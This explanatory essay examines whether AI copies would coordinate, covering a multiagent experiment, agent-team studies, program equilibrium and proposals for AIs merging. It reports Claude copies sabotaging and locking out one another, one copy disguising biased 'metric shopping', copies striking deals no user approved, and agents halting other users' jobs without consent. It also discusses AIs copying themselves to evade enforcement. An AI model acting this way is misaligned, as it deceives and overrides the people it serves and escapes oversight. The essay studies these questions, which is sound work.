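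Hanson expected all the workers in one range of tasks to be copies of a single, intensively trained emulation, and he allowed that they would coordinate a bit better as a result. But he saw no reason for this better coordination to extend to a whole civilisation. He observed that values are well integrated within a brain, fairly well within a team, and much less so within a nation or a species. He also thought that property rights, contracts and trade could deliver most of Shulman's gains more cheaply. For example, an emulation could agree before being copied that each copy's life would end when that copy could no longer pay for its computing.

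A more recent thought experiment supposes that the AI industry has scanned the brain of the mathematician John von Neumann and is running billions of copies of him on servers around the world, and that the copies come to think it would be better if they were in charge. One view is that they would never decide anything collectively, because cooperating even with a near-copy of oneself is hard. Each would mostly work for the people who had created it or whom it worked with most closely. People who expect copies to unite would answer that billions of minds with the same values and way of thinking are closer to a single agent than any nation is.

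Whether the copies cooperated would depend a lot on von Neumann's own goals. If he wanted the world run on certain principles, every copy could work for that and wouldn't mind which of them governed. If he wanted to run it himself, billions of copies would each want the same position. The copies would also all remember owning the same house. A human brain surely holds both kinds of goal, so the copies might unite to gain power and then quarrel over how to share it.

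### Three copies with conflicting instructions

Researchers have put real copies of a model in a similar position, on a much smaller scale. For Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), they started three copies of one Claude model, each on its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). They told each copy to convert a Python program on a fourth machine into another language, but named a different language for each. None of the copies knew about the others at the start. Each episode lasted four hours, and the researchers ran 120 with each model.

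Copies of every model tested routinely came into conflict. They soon treated one another's changes as deliberate obstruction. They sabotaged one another's work while protecting their own, and sometimes disguised what they were doing.

Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups. A run ended by force if one copy locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to continue, and by truce if all the copies agreed on a resolution. The remaining runs never settled. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within two hours, and 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce.

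In many of the peaceful endings, the copies realized that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They removed their sabotage, wrote apologies and asked a human to step in. But the 98% figure covers only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one copy won by force before the copies undid this and made peace. Anthropic therefore doesn't treat the newer models as simply better behaved, and warns that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly.

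In several Mythos 5 runs, the copies agreed to settle the matter by comparing how well the program performed in each language and giving the codebase to the winner. The copy told to use Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust, and in its private reasoning it warned itself not to be caught "metric shopping". Rust won, and the copies working in Go and TypeScript handed over the code.

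The contest ended the fighting, but two of the three instructions went unfulfilled because the losing copies accepted a deal that no user had approved. A person who hires an agent would usually want it to report the conflict instead. The contest also shows how much bargaining can remain between copies with exactly the same weights. The Rust copy behaved much like the firm that promotes its own design as the industry standard.

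The experiment shows that copies with identical weights can still conflict, since a different language in each copy's instructions was enough to set them against one another. It doesn't show that copies are unable to share a goal, because nobody had given them one. It also doesn't show that they handle such conflicts worse than people do. Three human engineers with the same secret, contradictory orders might also have begun by reversing one another's changes, though they would probably have contacted each other sooner.

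It is also uncertain why Mythos 5 made peace so reliably. *patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, a LessWrong post that shared the study, leaves open whether the behaviour emerged on its own or Anthropic trained the model to cooperate. If training produced it, copies of another company's model might not behave the same way. Either way, the truces show that copies with opposed instructions can agree to stop fighting.

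### One agent for everyone, or one agent each

The three programming languages were completely incompatible. People who share a budget or a calendar more often make competing requests that leave room for compromise. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied this milder kind of conflict. It compared a coordinator, a single agent that served every user, with teams in which each user had a separate agent. Only some teams could exchange messages. The researchers gave the agents no shared goal.

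They built 77 scenarios in four settings. In the first, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for AI computing that was too small for all their jobs. In the second, four programmers each wanted a correction added to a shared program before a deadline, but there was time to test only some of them. In the third, urgent patients called a fully booked clinic, which could fit them in only by moving routine appointments. In the fourth, groups of 4 to 16 people made a joint food order or booking, and one person in each group had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish.

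The table shows how Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 performed when the team members could exchange messages. The figures for the computing budget and the program corrections are percentages of the highest value possible. The clinic figures are the percentage of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Setting | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
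|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Program corrections | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In the fourth setting, the coordinator honoured the special request about twice as often as the team did. Teams that couldn't exchange messages reached only 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5 on the computing budget.

Selfishness explains less of this than one might expect. As the teams sharing the computing budget grew from 4 to 16 agents, the proportion of agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. The larger teams faced different scenarios, so size may not be the only cause. This looks like the decline in effort that Olson predicted for large groups, but Olson's free riders profit from holding back, while an agent that never acts does nothing for its own user.

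Aggression didn't explain the low scores either. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or reduced other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode, while Opus 5 agents never did. Yet episodes with such interference usually scored higher than other episodes of the same scenario. The interfering agents may have been doing some of the prioritising that the other agents weren't.

Paliskara and colleagues then tried to fix the teams, and the results help to explain why they had done poorly. In the computing setting, they added a leader with no jobs of its own and told it to get the most valuable work done. Every version with a leader beat the leaderless team. When they also told the leader to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator, even though each user still had a separate agent.

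When all the agents in the programming setting were told the release manager's order of priority and a leader announced which correction to drop, the teams achieved 97% of the possible value, more than the coordinator had. Opus 5 teams did about as well without the leader, as long as they knew the order. A shared list of priorities is close to a common objective, so this is the study's best evidence that giving separate agents a common objective can make them work together. But the list also gave the agents information they had lacked, and the 97% figure comes from only five episodes per scenario.

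The coordinator and the team members in the main comparison also differed in information, not only in goals. The coordinator served everyone and started with every user's request, whereas each team member started with only one. In half of the clinic scenarios, each patient's relevant facts arrived in a single call, and the coordinator's lead with GPT-5.6-sol was only 4 points (96.8% against 92.8%). In the other half, the facts were scattered over several calls, and the lead was almost 36 points (92.6% against 56.9%). The patients' interests conflicted in much the same way in both halves, so most of the GPT-5.6-sol team's shortfall came from failing to combine the facts.

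With Opus 5, information was less of a problem. When an urgent patient missed the deadline in the scattered scenarios, some agent had all the facts by the end in 80% of cases. The agents often booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. On comparable episodes, Opus 5 teams scored 81.0% without messages and 69.5% with them, though agents without messages could still read one another's notes on patients. Adding three instructions, including a rule against sending urgent patients elsewhere, raised the team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator's 84.3% can't be fairly compared with that 95.3%, because the coordinator worked without those instructions.

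A simpler problem caused the joint orders and bookings to fail. The agent completing them often had not yet read the special request. In at least 94% of the episodes in which a team completed its order or booking, somebody had sent the request to that agent, but it had reached the agent's working text by then in only 47–67% of them, depending on the model. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 episodes unchanged, 45.5% succeeded, compared with 73.1% when the agent could not complete the order until it had read its messages.

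Giving each user a separate agent made the group worse off in all four of the study's settings, even when all the agents were copies of one model. However, conflicting goals were only one of several causes, and some of the most effective fixes left every agent working for its own user. The researchers plan to release 74 of the scenarios as a benchmark, MAMUBench. A version in which separate agents shared one objective but still received their information piecemeal would better isolate the effect of goals.

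### Matched values and poor coordination

Such a version might well show that a gap remains. In his reply to Shulman, Hanson wrote that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". He accepted that agents who share values can coordinate better, but thought that the improvement might be small and that keeping their values aligned might take a lot of effort. Critics have answered that most of the difficulty of coordination in the real world comes from differences in values, and have asked what else could cause it.

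Parties whose goals don't conflict may still struggle to coordinate because they lack information. *Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems*, a post whose title states its thesis, gives the example of people who make doilies. They know that customers somewhere would happily buy one, and neither side has any reason to obstruct the other, but they still have to find each other. The post argues that such problems have become more common as cheap long-distance communication has taken people beyond the small, face-to-face groups in which humans evolved to cooperate.

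Copies with a perfectly shared goal can fail in the same way. Suppose ten copies face ten tasks and want all of them done, but each copy can do only one. If they can't communicate and each picks a task at random, the chance that nobody picks a given task is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. With a thousand copies and a thousand tasks, it is about 37%. On average, more than a third of the work goes undone, even though every copy does a task and wants the same outcome. They would do far worse if they all picked the same task.

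This difficulty doesn't arise in the public-goods game, because each contribution adds the same amount whatever the others do. With the ten tasks, a copy's work is wasted if another copy has already done the same task. The copies could solve this by marking their choices on a shared list, and copies with a common objective would have no reason to lie on it, as rivals might. But every copy would have to read the list before choosing, and the agents in the joint food orders often acted before reading their messages.

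## How AI systems could make and keep agreements

In the public-goods game, a goal that the copies only partly shared was enough to make each of them contribute. Cooperation is much harder to achieve in other games. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, in *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, imagines two agents that each provide half of a service and choose the quality of their half on a scale from 0 to 100, in steps of 10. The lower choice sets the overall quality, and each agent scores one point for every point of overall quality. The agent that chose the lower quality also gets a bonus of 22 points, which the two split if they tie.

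If both agents choose 100, each scores 111. An agent that drops to 90 while the other stays at 100 scores 112, so each has a reason to drop. At 90, each has the same reason to drop to 80, and this continues until both choose 0 and score 11. Although the agents want nearly the same thing, each scores 90% less than the 111 they could have secured with a binding promise to choose 100.

### What a binding promise is worth

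In an online debate about whether AIs would coordinate better than people, one participant argued that war breaks out only when the two sides disagree about who would win. If they agreed, they could settle on the likely result without fighting. The reply was an example in which both sides know the odds and fight anyway.

Suppose countries A and B both know that A would win a war with probability 0.9, and that the war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could roll a ten-sided die instead. On a 1 to 9, A takes over B, and on a 10, B stays independent. Both have the same chances as in a war, and each saves $1 trillion.

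But if nobody can enforce the deal, A will attack even after losing the roll, as long as conquering B is worth more than about $1.1 trillion to it. If B joins the lottery and honours a losing roll, its chance of defeat is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. Say B values its independence at *V* trillion dollars. Fighting straight away is worth 0.1*V* − 1 to B, while joining the lottery is worth only 0.01*V* − 0.1, so B does better to fight if *V* is more than 10. Paying B to surrender doesn't help either, because once A is in control it can take the payment back.

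Some wars have other causes. A government may gain prestige from a war while its citizens bear the costs, and rivals may bluff about their strength. But the example shows that perfect information isn't enough to prevent war, since the lack of enforcement still costs each side $1 trillion.

### Merging instead of trading

In a mailing-list message titled *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) considered two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but end up with a larger organisation whose managers and staff serve their own interests. Dai thought that two AIs could have the advantages of a merger without that lasting problem. The procedure described next includes details that others added later.

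1. The AIs establish what each of them wants and agree how much weight each goal will get.
2. They build a third AI to pursue the weighted average of their goals, in a place that both can watch.
3. Each checks during construction that the new AI really will pursue that average.
4. Both transfer their information and physical assets to it, perhaps a little at a time, and shut down.

Two AIs could merge into a successor that maximises *wU*₁ + (1 − *w*)*U*₂, where *U*₁ and *U*₂ are their utility functions and *w* is the first AI's weight. If A and B had been AIs that merged this way, neither would have remained to attack the other after the roll.

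Dai considered it much easier to check a new AI under construction than to prove what code an existing one is running. Two AIs could also skip building a successor and each rewrite its own goals to match the compromise. Each would then need assurance that the other had done so, perhaps from a trusted third party, but there is no third party when only two AIs remain. Building a successor avoids this problem, and Dai suggested that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

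Noble families tried something similar when they married their children to each other to end feuds, and a grandchild might inherit both estates. But nobody can set a child's values in advance, and parents usually hand over their property as late as they can.

Dai returned to the idea in 2019 in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. Robin Hanson had compared people in a world of far more capable robots to retirees choosing a country. Hanson thought people could live safely in such a world if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property. Dai replied that AIs able to merge would not need laws among themselves, and so would have no reason of their own to keep the laws that people relied on. Dai also argued that an AI designed to let people shut it down or alter it might be unable to merge with one that lacked this feature,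 which would put the safer design at a competitive disadvantage.

### How a merged AI would divide things

A successor AI that maximizes a weighted sum of two AIs' goals can be an awkward way for them to share resources. Suppose one AI wants paperclips, the other wants staples, and they pool 100 units of steel, each of which can make three paperclips or two staples. With equal weights, the successor makes only paperclips, because it gets more of them per unit. If the weights sum to 1, it switches entirely to staples once their weight passes 0.6. No choice of weights makes it prefer an even split. One proposed remedy is for the AIs to bargain over the odds of a lottery that picks the weights, which could give each an even chance of getting all the steel.

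Fixed weights cause a different problem when the parties have different beliefs, as Critch (2017) proved in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*. The result concerns Pareto optimal policies, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for another. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates it with a robot that will divide a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

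| Robot's policy | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| Always split the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Give it all to Alice if red, all to Bob if green | 0.9 × 30 = 27 | 0.9 × 30 = 27 |

Both prefer the second policy, which is in effect a bet on the colour. A robot with fixed weights can't follow that policy, because the colour doesn't affect how much either of them enjoys the cake. With equal weights, the robot would always split the cake.

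Critch showed that a Pareto-optimal agent must judge how well an action would serve each party by that party's own beliefs, and must multiply each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what the agent has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight is multiplied by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, a ratio of 9 to 1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27 in the robot's sum, while splitting it scores 20. After three independent observations that each favoured Alice this much, the ratio would be 729 to 1 and Bob's wishes would count for almost nothing.

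Bob would have agreed to this in advance because he expected to gain. He might still refuse to accept the outcome, and Critch and Russell note that such contracts depend on the parties' willingness to uphold them after the bets are settled. In Dai's scheme, Bob would already have handed over everything he could use to resist. If the parties have the same beliefs, their weights never change and the simple weighted sum is correct.

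The theorem assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. It doesn't determine their starting weights, because even a policy that serves Alice and ignores Bob is Pareto optimal. Critch lists several problems that a full theory of negotiation would have to solve. For example, Alice might exaggerate how well she could do without a deal to get a larger starting weight.

### Programs that read each other's code

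Two AIs might instead stay separate and let each other inspect how they make decisions. The standard test case is the two-player prisoner's dilemma. In Conitzer's version, each player scores 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 3 and the other scores 0. Whatever the other player does, a player scores 1 more by defecting, so two selfish players defect and get 1 each.

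*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) changes the game so that each player submits a computer program to make the move, and each program can read the other's text. One such program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and otherwise defects. If the second player submits this program, the first player can either submit the same program, in which case both cooperate, or submit a different one, in which case the second player's program defects.

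| First player's program | First player's move | Second player's move | First player's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same program | Cooperate | Cooperate | 2 |
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | 0 |
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | 1 |

If the first player submits any other program, its text also differs from the second player's, so the second player's program defects and the first player scores at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching programs, so the pair is what Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. The players cooperate in a single round without a court, a reputation to protect or any concern for each other.

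Tennenholtz also proved that, in any game, programs of this kind can sustain every outcome that the players' strategies could produce, provided that each player gets at least as much as it would if all the others set out to punish it. These outcomes can be lopsided. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, one program could always cooperate while the other cooperated only 60% of the time, for average scores of 1.2 and 2.4 respectively. Both players would still do better than the 1 they would each get from mutual defection. The theorem therefore explains how programs could keep almost any bargain, but it doesn't determine which one they would make.

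Cooperation that depends on exact copying is fragile, because one extra space in either program's text makes both defect. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. They study a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot looks for this proof in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can describe how programs behave.

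Two FairBots cooperate, even though each seems stuck waiting for a proof about the other. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains why in roughly these steps.

1. Let *P* be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If a proof of *P* exists, each FairBot will find it and cooperate. So if *P* is provable, *P* is true.
3. Peano arithmetic can itself prove the conclusion of step 2, because it follows from the text of the two programs.
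4. By a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, whenever Peano arithmetic can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P*.
5. A proof of *P* therefore exists, and both FairBots find it and cooperate.

As long as the axioms prove only true statements about these programs, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. Barasz and colleagues mainly object that FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, and so scores 2 when it could have scored 3 by defecting. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that always cooperate.

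A program could also simulate its opponent to see what it does, but two programs that simulate each other would never finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that cooperates with some small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its move. When two such programs meet, the simulations run for 20 levels on average before one cooperates without simulating further. Every level above copies that move, so both programs cooperate. Against a program that always defects, this program loses little, scoring 0.95 on average instead of 1.

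*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) formalizes the theory of proof-based cooperation in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It also studies programs with only partial information about their opponents. In its prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency made higher levels of cooperation stable. Transparency also increased cooperation in a model of evolution where higher-scoring programs become more common.

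Practice has lagged behind theory. A real program can only search for proofs up to some length, and Levine lists as an open problem how long a proof two FairBots would need to cooperate. Barasz and colleagues answered "no, not yet" when asked whether their results meant that intelligent agents would cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. Glass (2026) reports in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that in a 2013 tournament where programs received each other's code, the top three ignored it and played at random.

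Language models have made it easier for AI systems to read other programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models the code of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right about 88% of the programs when their class names were hidden, and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled. These were short programs written by people, so the result is little evidence of how well models can read a neural network. A 12% error rate is also high for an agent that would lose everything if the other side broke its promise.

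Glass wrote strategies as short English documents instead of code. In each round, one player either split a sum of money or kept it all, and a Claude model read both players' documents to decide which. Seven of the nine strategies based their decisions on the other player's document, and all seven outscored the other two, "always share" and "always take". However, two of the seven kept all the money when they played each other, because one refused to share with players that were too generous to exploiters and the other refused to share with players that exploited the generous. Agents that can read each other perfectly well may still fail to cooperate because they disagree about which rules to enforce.

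### Deciders whose choices match

An older idea is that sufficiently similar players should cooperate even without exchanging code. In the 1960s, the game theorist Anatol Rapoport argued that two rational players who know each other to be rational could cooperate. A later version of the argument, quoted by Barasz and colleagues, compares the players to two good students who must get the same answer to the same sum. If both players will make the same choice, each gets a payoff of 2 by cooperating or 1 by defecting, so each should cooperate. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this "superrationality".

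Cooperating can be the better choice even if the players' moves don't always match. Suppose the players choose alike with probability *p*, whichever move they make. A player who cooperates can expect 2*p*, and a player who defects can expect *p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − 2*p*. Cooperating is better if *p* is above 0.75. Two copies of one model with nearly identical instructions might well choose alike that often, while two human strangers probably wouldn't.

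Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that a player would be most glad to learn it had taken. It favors cooperating here, because a player who learns that it has cooperated also learns that its twin probably has. Causal decision theory counts only an action's effects. It recommends defecting, because a player's move doesn't affect its twin's, and the player gains 1 by defecting whatever the twin does. Two perfect copies that both reason causally will therefore make the same move, which is to defect.

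Similarity helps only if the copies already reason in a way that takes advantage of it. The Claude copies with conflicting instructions had identical weights, yet they first turned to sabotage, although many later made truces. Making the same choice also doesn't commit the copies to keep making it, so if one learns something that changes its answer, the other has no promise to rely on.

### Whether real AI systems could do any of this

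Dai's formula needs two utility functions, and today's neural networks don't contain anything that engineers could copy out as one. Defenders of the proposal have answered that the AIs could isolate the parts of their networks that encode what they value and optimise for a weighted average of the outputs, or they could negotiate terms in ordinary language and train a successor on the result. The second answer seems better in that it needs no formula, but it requires a training method that reliably produces the goals its designers intended, which human developers don't yet have. If the two AIs also lacked one, they would be handing all their resources to a successor whose goals might differ from those they had agreed on.

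Verification is at least as hard. One sceptic compared AIs reading each other's code to people coordinating by looking at each other's brain scans, which is a fair description of the present. Levine writes that even the engineers who design a model often can't understand its thinking except by reading its chain of thought, and that newer models can increasingly reason without one. An AI could test a copy of its partner in a sealed environment, but building an environment that convinces the copy may be as hard for AIs as for people. The usual reply is that sufficiently intelligent systems would solve these problems, or design a successor whose workings were easy to read. They might, but that assumes the ability the argument is supposed to establish. Still, an AI's weights can be inspected and copied exactly, whereas a human negotiator can offer only words, records and a reputation.

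Even readable code may not be the code that is running. An AI could show its partner a program chosen for its effect on the partner, and an AI that always disclosed its true code might be easy to exploit. Building the successor jointly reduces the problem, because both parties watch the same machine from the start. Making commitments in small steps also helps. In one scheme that Conitzer describes, two players take turns adding the binding line "with probability 40%, cooperate" to their programs. If the second player refuses to add its first line, the other will defect 60% of the time. The refuser gets at most 3 when the other cooperates and 1 when it defects, so it can expect at most 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8. Continuing brings both players close to 2. Neither has to take the whole risk of going first, although each still has to know that the lines it sees will govern the other's move.

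Software may be harder to punish than people. A person who breaks a contract has a body that the police can find, while a program might copy itself to another country and carry on under a different name. This is a serious objection to ordinary contracts between AIs, but a weaker one to a merger that transfers physical assets, since a fugitive copy can't take a factory or a power station with it. The copy would still have its knowledge and whatever computers it could reach, so the successor could not be sure that it had no rivals.

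None of these methods settles who gets what. Two AIs that could enforce any deal might still fail to agree on one, like the two firms that each wanted their own design as the industry standard. Dai considered enforcement the bigger obstacle in practice. He pointed to the shirking, infighting and red tape in large companies, where everyone might accept a deal to stop if anyone could enforce it. His critics offered children fighting over a toy and couples arguing about the dishes as counterexamples. Reading each other's goals could also help AIs reach a deal, because it would expose bluffs about the least each would accept. However, an AI that could rewrite itself might make itself refuse low offers before its goals were read. Barasz and colleagues found that their programs turn other games into bargaining problems without resolving them, and they left open how even three programs with full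 access to each other's code would divide a prize.

The objections are strongest against the idea that AIs could look into each other's networks and see what they want, and much weaker against the use of simple programs for limited purposes. Conitzer's two service providers wouldn't need to understand each other. They could give control over quality to a ten-line program that both can read, on a computer that neither can tamper with. Humans can use such programs too, so the advantage for AIs would mainly be speed and the number of deals they could make.

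### The argument from competition

Dai also makes an argument that doesn't depend on any particular method. Evolution produced human minds by making small changes to the minds of earlier animals. AI designers, or competition among AIs, will eventually be able to explore a far wider range of possible minds. Some of these are bound to be much better at coordination than people are. Because coordination is a large competitive advantage, designers will look for such minds and competition will favour them.

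One objection from biology is that natural selection often favors animals that benefit from cooperation without contributing to it. Dai replied that he meant cooperation with a mechanism that makes it mutual, as in FairBot or a merger. Free riders do well among unconditional cooperators but gain nothing from partners that can detect them. Critics have also pointed out that a superhuman AI would presumably be superhuman at cheating. It would also be better at catching cheats, and nobody has shown which ability grows faster.

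Dai conceded that the best coordinators might lose if their designs gave up something else of value, though he saw no particular reason to expect this. One possible reason is that the people who choose which AIs to build and copy want agents that serve them, and often don't want those agents to reach private understandings with other people's agents. A customer, for example, would reject a purchasing agent that merged its goals with the seller's. As long as customers and developers do the selecting, they will favour agents that keep the agreements their principals have approved, which is a narrower ability than the one Dai describes.

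The argument also includes no timeline. It concerns the minds that would win after a long search, and coordination could improve gradually from one generation of models to the next. If it does, people would see AI systems make small, checkable agreements well before any of them could merge.

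## How the parts pool what they know

Parts that share one objective don't need to bargain or enforce promises, but they can still do badly if each sees only some of the facts. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes two agents checking whether a customer received the right connector. One knows which of two types the customer ordered, and the other knows which type arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent should put the chance of a match at 50%, whatever it has seen. The agents would learn nothing by exchanging these estimates, even though both are correct, but they could settle the question by telling each other the types.

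### Dispersed knowledge and the theory of teams

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a planner who had all the relevant facts would face only a problem of logic, but that nobody has them all. Much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places. A shipper, for example, makes his living by knowing which vessels would otherwise sail half empty. A central office has to work from statistics, which lump together items whose differences in location or quality may matter to the decision. Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot", who would learn what he needed to know about the rest of the economy from prices.

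Hayek pointed out that even a single mind that knew every detail would not rework its whole plan whenever something changed. It would attach a number to each scarce resource and consult those numbers. He thought such a mind was impossible, but an AI that could gather every detail quickly might resemble one. That AI would therefore need summaries too, and a summary can leave out the fact that matters, as the 50% estimates do.

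The people in Hayek's economy have different ends. The economist Jacob Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, studied a simpler kind of organisation, which he called a team. Roy Radner (2018), who developed the theory with him, defines a team as decision-makers who have the same interests and beliefs but control different things and may have different information. The economist Theodore Groves noted that such a team has no incentive problem. AI copies with a common objective fit this description well.

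Kenneth Arrow's *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation* (1982) analysed a team of managers who each know only their own stock of a material. Suppose one manager has steel and the other has glass. One unit of each makes a product worth $1, and a unit of either is worth $0.40 if its manager uses it separately. Each manager has either 2 or 10 units, with equal probability, and must decide how many to commit to the joint product without knowing the other's stock. Both want the highest total value. Arrow proved that the best rule in such cases is for each manager to commit whatever he has up to a fixed ceiling. With these numbers, the best ceiling is 2 units.

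| Stocks | Probability | Each knows both stocks | Each commits at most 2 | Each commits everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 1/4 | $10.00 | $8.40 | $10.00 |
| 10 and 2 | 1/2 | $5.20 | $5.20 | $2.00 |
| 2 and 2 | 1/4 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Average | | $5.60 | $5.20 | $4.00 |

In the last column, both managers commit everything and together average $4.00, less than the $4.80 they would get by never cooperating. Yet neither can improve the result by changing his rule alone. If a manager with 10 units expects the other to commit everything, each extra unit he commits has an even chance of being matched, so it is worth $0.50 on average, against $0.40 if he keeps it. To do better, the managers would have to choose their rules together beforehand or tell each other their stocks. Sharing their stocks is worth doing if the messages cost less than the $0.40 they add to the best average.

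### Planning for several agents

Arrow's managers each decide once. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013, originally from 2000), Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman asked how hard it is to plan for a team that acts over many steps. At each step, every agent receives its own observation and chooses an action. Their combined actions affect what happens next and determine a reward that the whole team shares. The planner must determine whether any set of rules, one for each agent, reaches a given expected total reward.

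For one agent with a partial view, exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. With two or more agents, the problem is NEXP-complete, so no method can solve every case in polynomial time. Any exact method will most likely need doubly exponential time. For example, 2¹⁰ is about a thousand, while 2 to the power of 2¹⁰ has 309 digits.

The proof uses a puzzle that helps explain the difficulty. Two agents have a set of patterned tiles and a huge grid. Each agent sees one position on the grid and names a tile for it without knowing the other's position or choice. They avoid a penalty only if the two tiles could belong to one consistent pattern. A single agent that saw both positions could name two tiles that fit together, but two agents can be sure of success only if they have agreed on the whole pattern in advance. For a grid a million squares long on each side, they would have to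 agree on a trillion squares.

A lone agent can combine everything it has observed into one estimate of the state of the world and plan from that. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) explains that a team usually has no such estimate. Each member also has to consider what the others may have seen and how they would respond to it.

These results concern perfect plans in the worst case, and they apply to human teams as much as to software. Real teams settle for plans that are good enough, and some problems are much easier. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), planning gets easier when the team can jointly observe the whole state and each agent's actions affect only its own part of the world. If such a team also has a single goal and every action carries the same penalty, a planner can find the best rules efficiently.

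Communication can remove the extra difficulty. Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, proved that if messages are free, planning for a team is no harder, in this sense, than planning for one agent. They also proved that members of such a team can do no better than to report everything they observe. Their proofs assume that messages arrive instantly and without errors, and that every agent remembers all of them. How much copies gain from a common objective therefore depends on how close their communication comes to meeting these conditions.

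### What people and copies can pass on

People fall far short of pooling everything they know. A nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse without being able to say what she noticed, and written reports leave out whatever their writers thought unimportant. A copy of a language model can send everything it has read and written, word for word, but even that transcript omits whatever the network worked out without writing it down. Duplicating the copy's memory state would preserve more, but it would not combine the memories of two copies that have worked separately.

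Copies of a model can easily send each other transcripts, but reading them takes time and uses up the limited amount of text a model can consider at once. If 100 copies each wrote 50,000 words in a day, each would have to read 4.95 million words to keep up with the others, 99 times as much as it wrote. Anthropic observes that passing context to another agent takes about as many resources as acting on it. Distance also adds a delay that matters more to software than to people. A signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel 10,000 kilometres through optical fibre. Nobody would notice that delay in conversation, but a processor running at two billion cycles per second completes 100 million cycles in that time.

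Shorter messages take less time to read, and some lose no information. Suppose a machine has a 50% chance of being faulty, and three sensors, each right 70% of the time, err independently. If all three indicate a fault, the agents reading them can each report odds of 7 to 3. Multiplying these gives 343 to 27, or a 93% chance of a fault, which is what one agent with all three readings would conclude. In Chu and Shen's tests with orders and products, by contrast, the best formula for combining probability estimates gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while forwarding the specifications themselves gave it in all 60.

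It also helps to know what the other agent needs. In another of their tests, one agent held a table of yes-or-no entries and another knew which entry mattered. Each message could contain only 64 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The team answered 74 of 100 questions correctly when the first agent sent as much of the table as would fit, and all 100 when the second agent asked for the entry it needed. Asking had no advantage once a more compact code let the whole table fit into one message.

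A model can have all the information it needs and still fail to use it correctly. Given a compact table of 1,024 entries, Qwen3.5-27B looked up the right entry in 22 of 25 cases. It got all 25 right when the researchers let it reason for up to eight times as long, so its errors came from too little reasoning. A team that communicates less may therefore need to reason more to interpret its messages.

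Larger teams have had more trouble. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divided the data for 30 computing tasks, such as finding a maximum or sorting a list, among 2 to 100 copies of the same model. It tested three open models from 2025. The best of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, succeeded 36.9% of the time on average, and no team of 50 or more completed the tasks that required the most communication. DeepSeek teams succeeded less often when they communicated through shared files (32%) than when they broadcast messages to everyone (40%).

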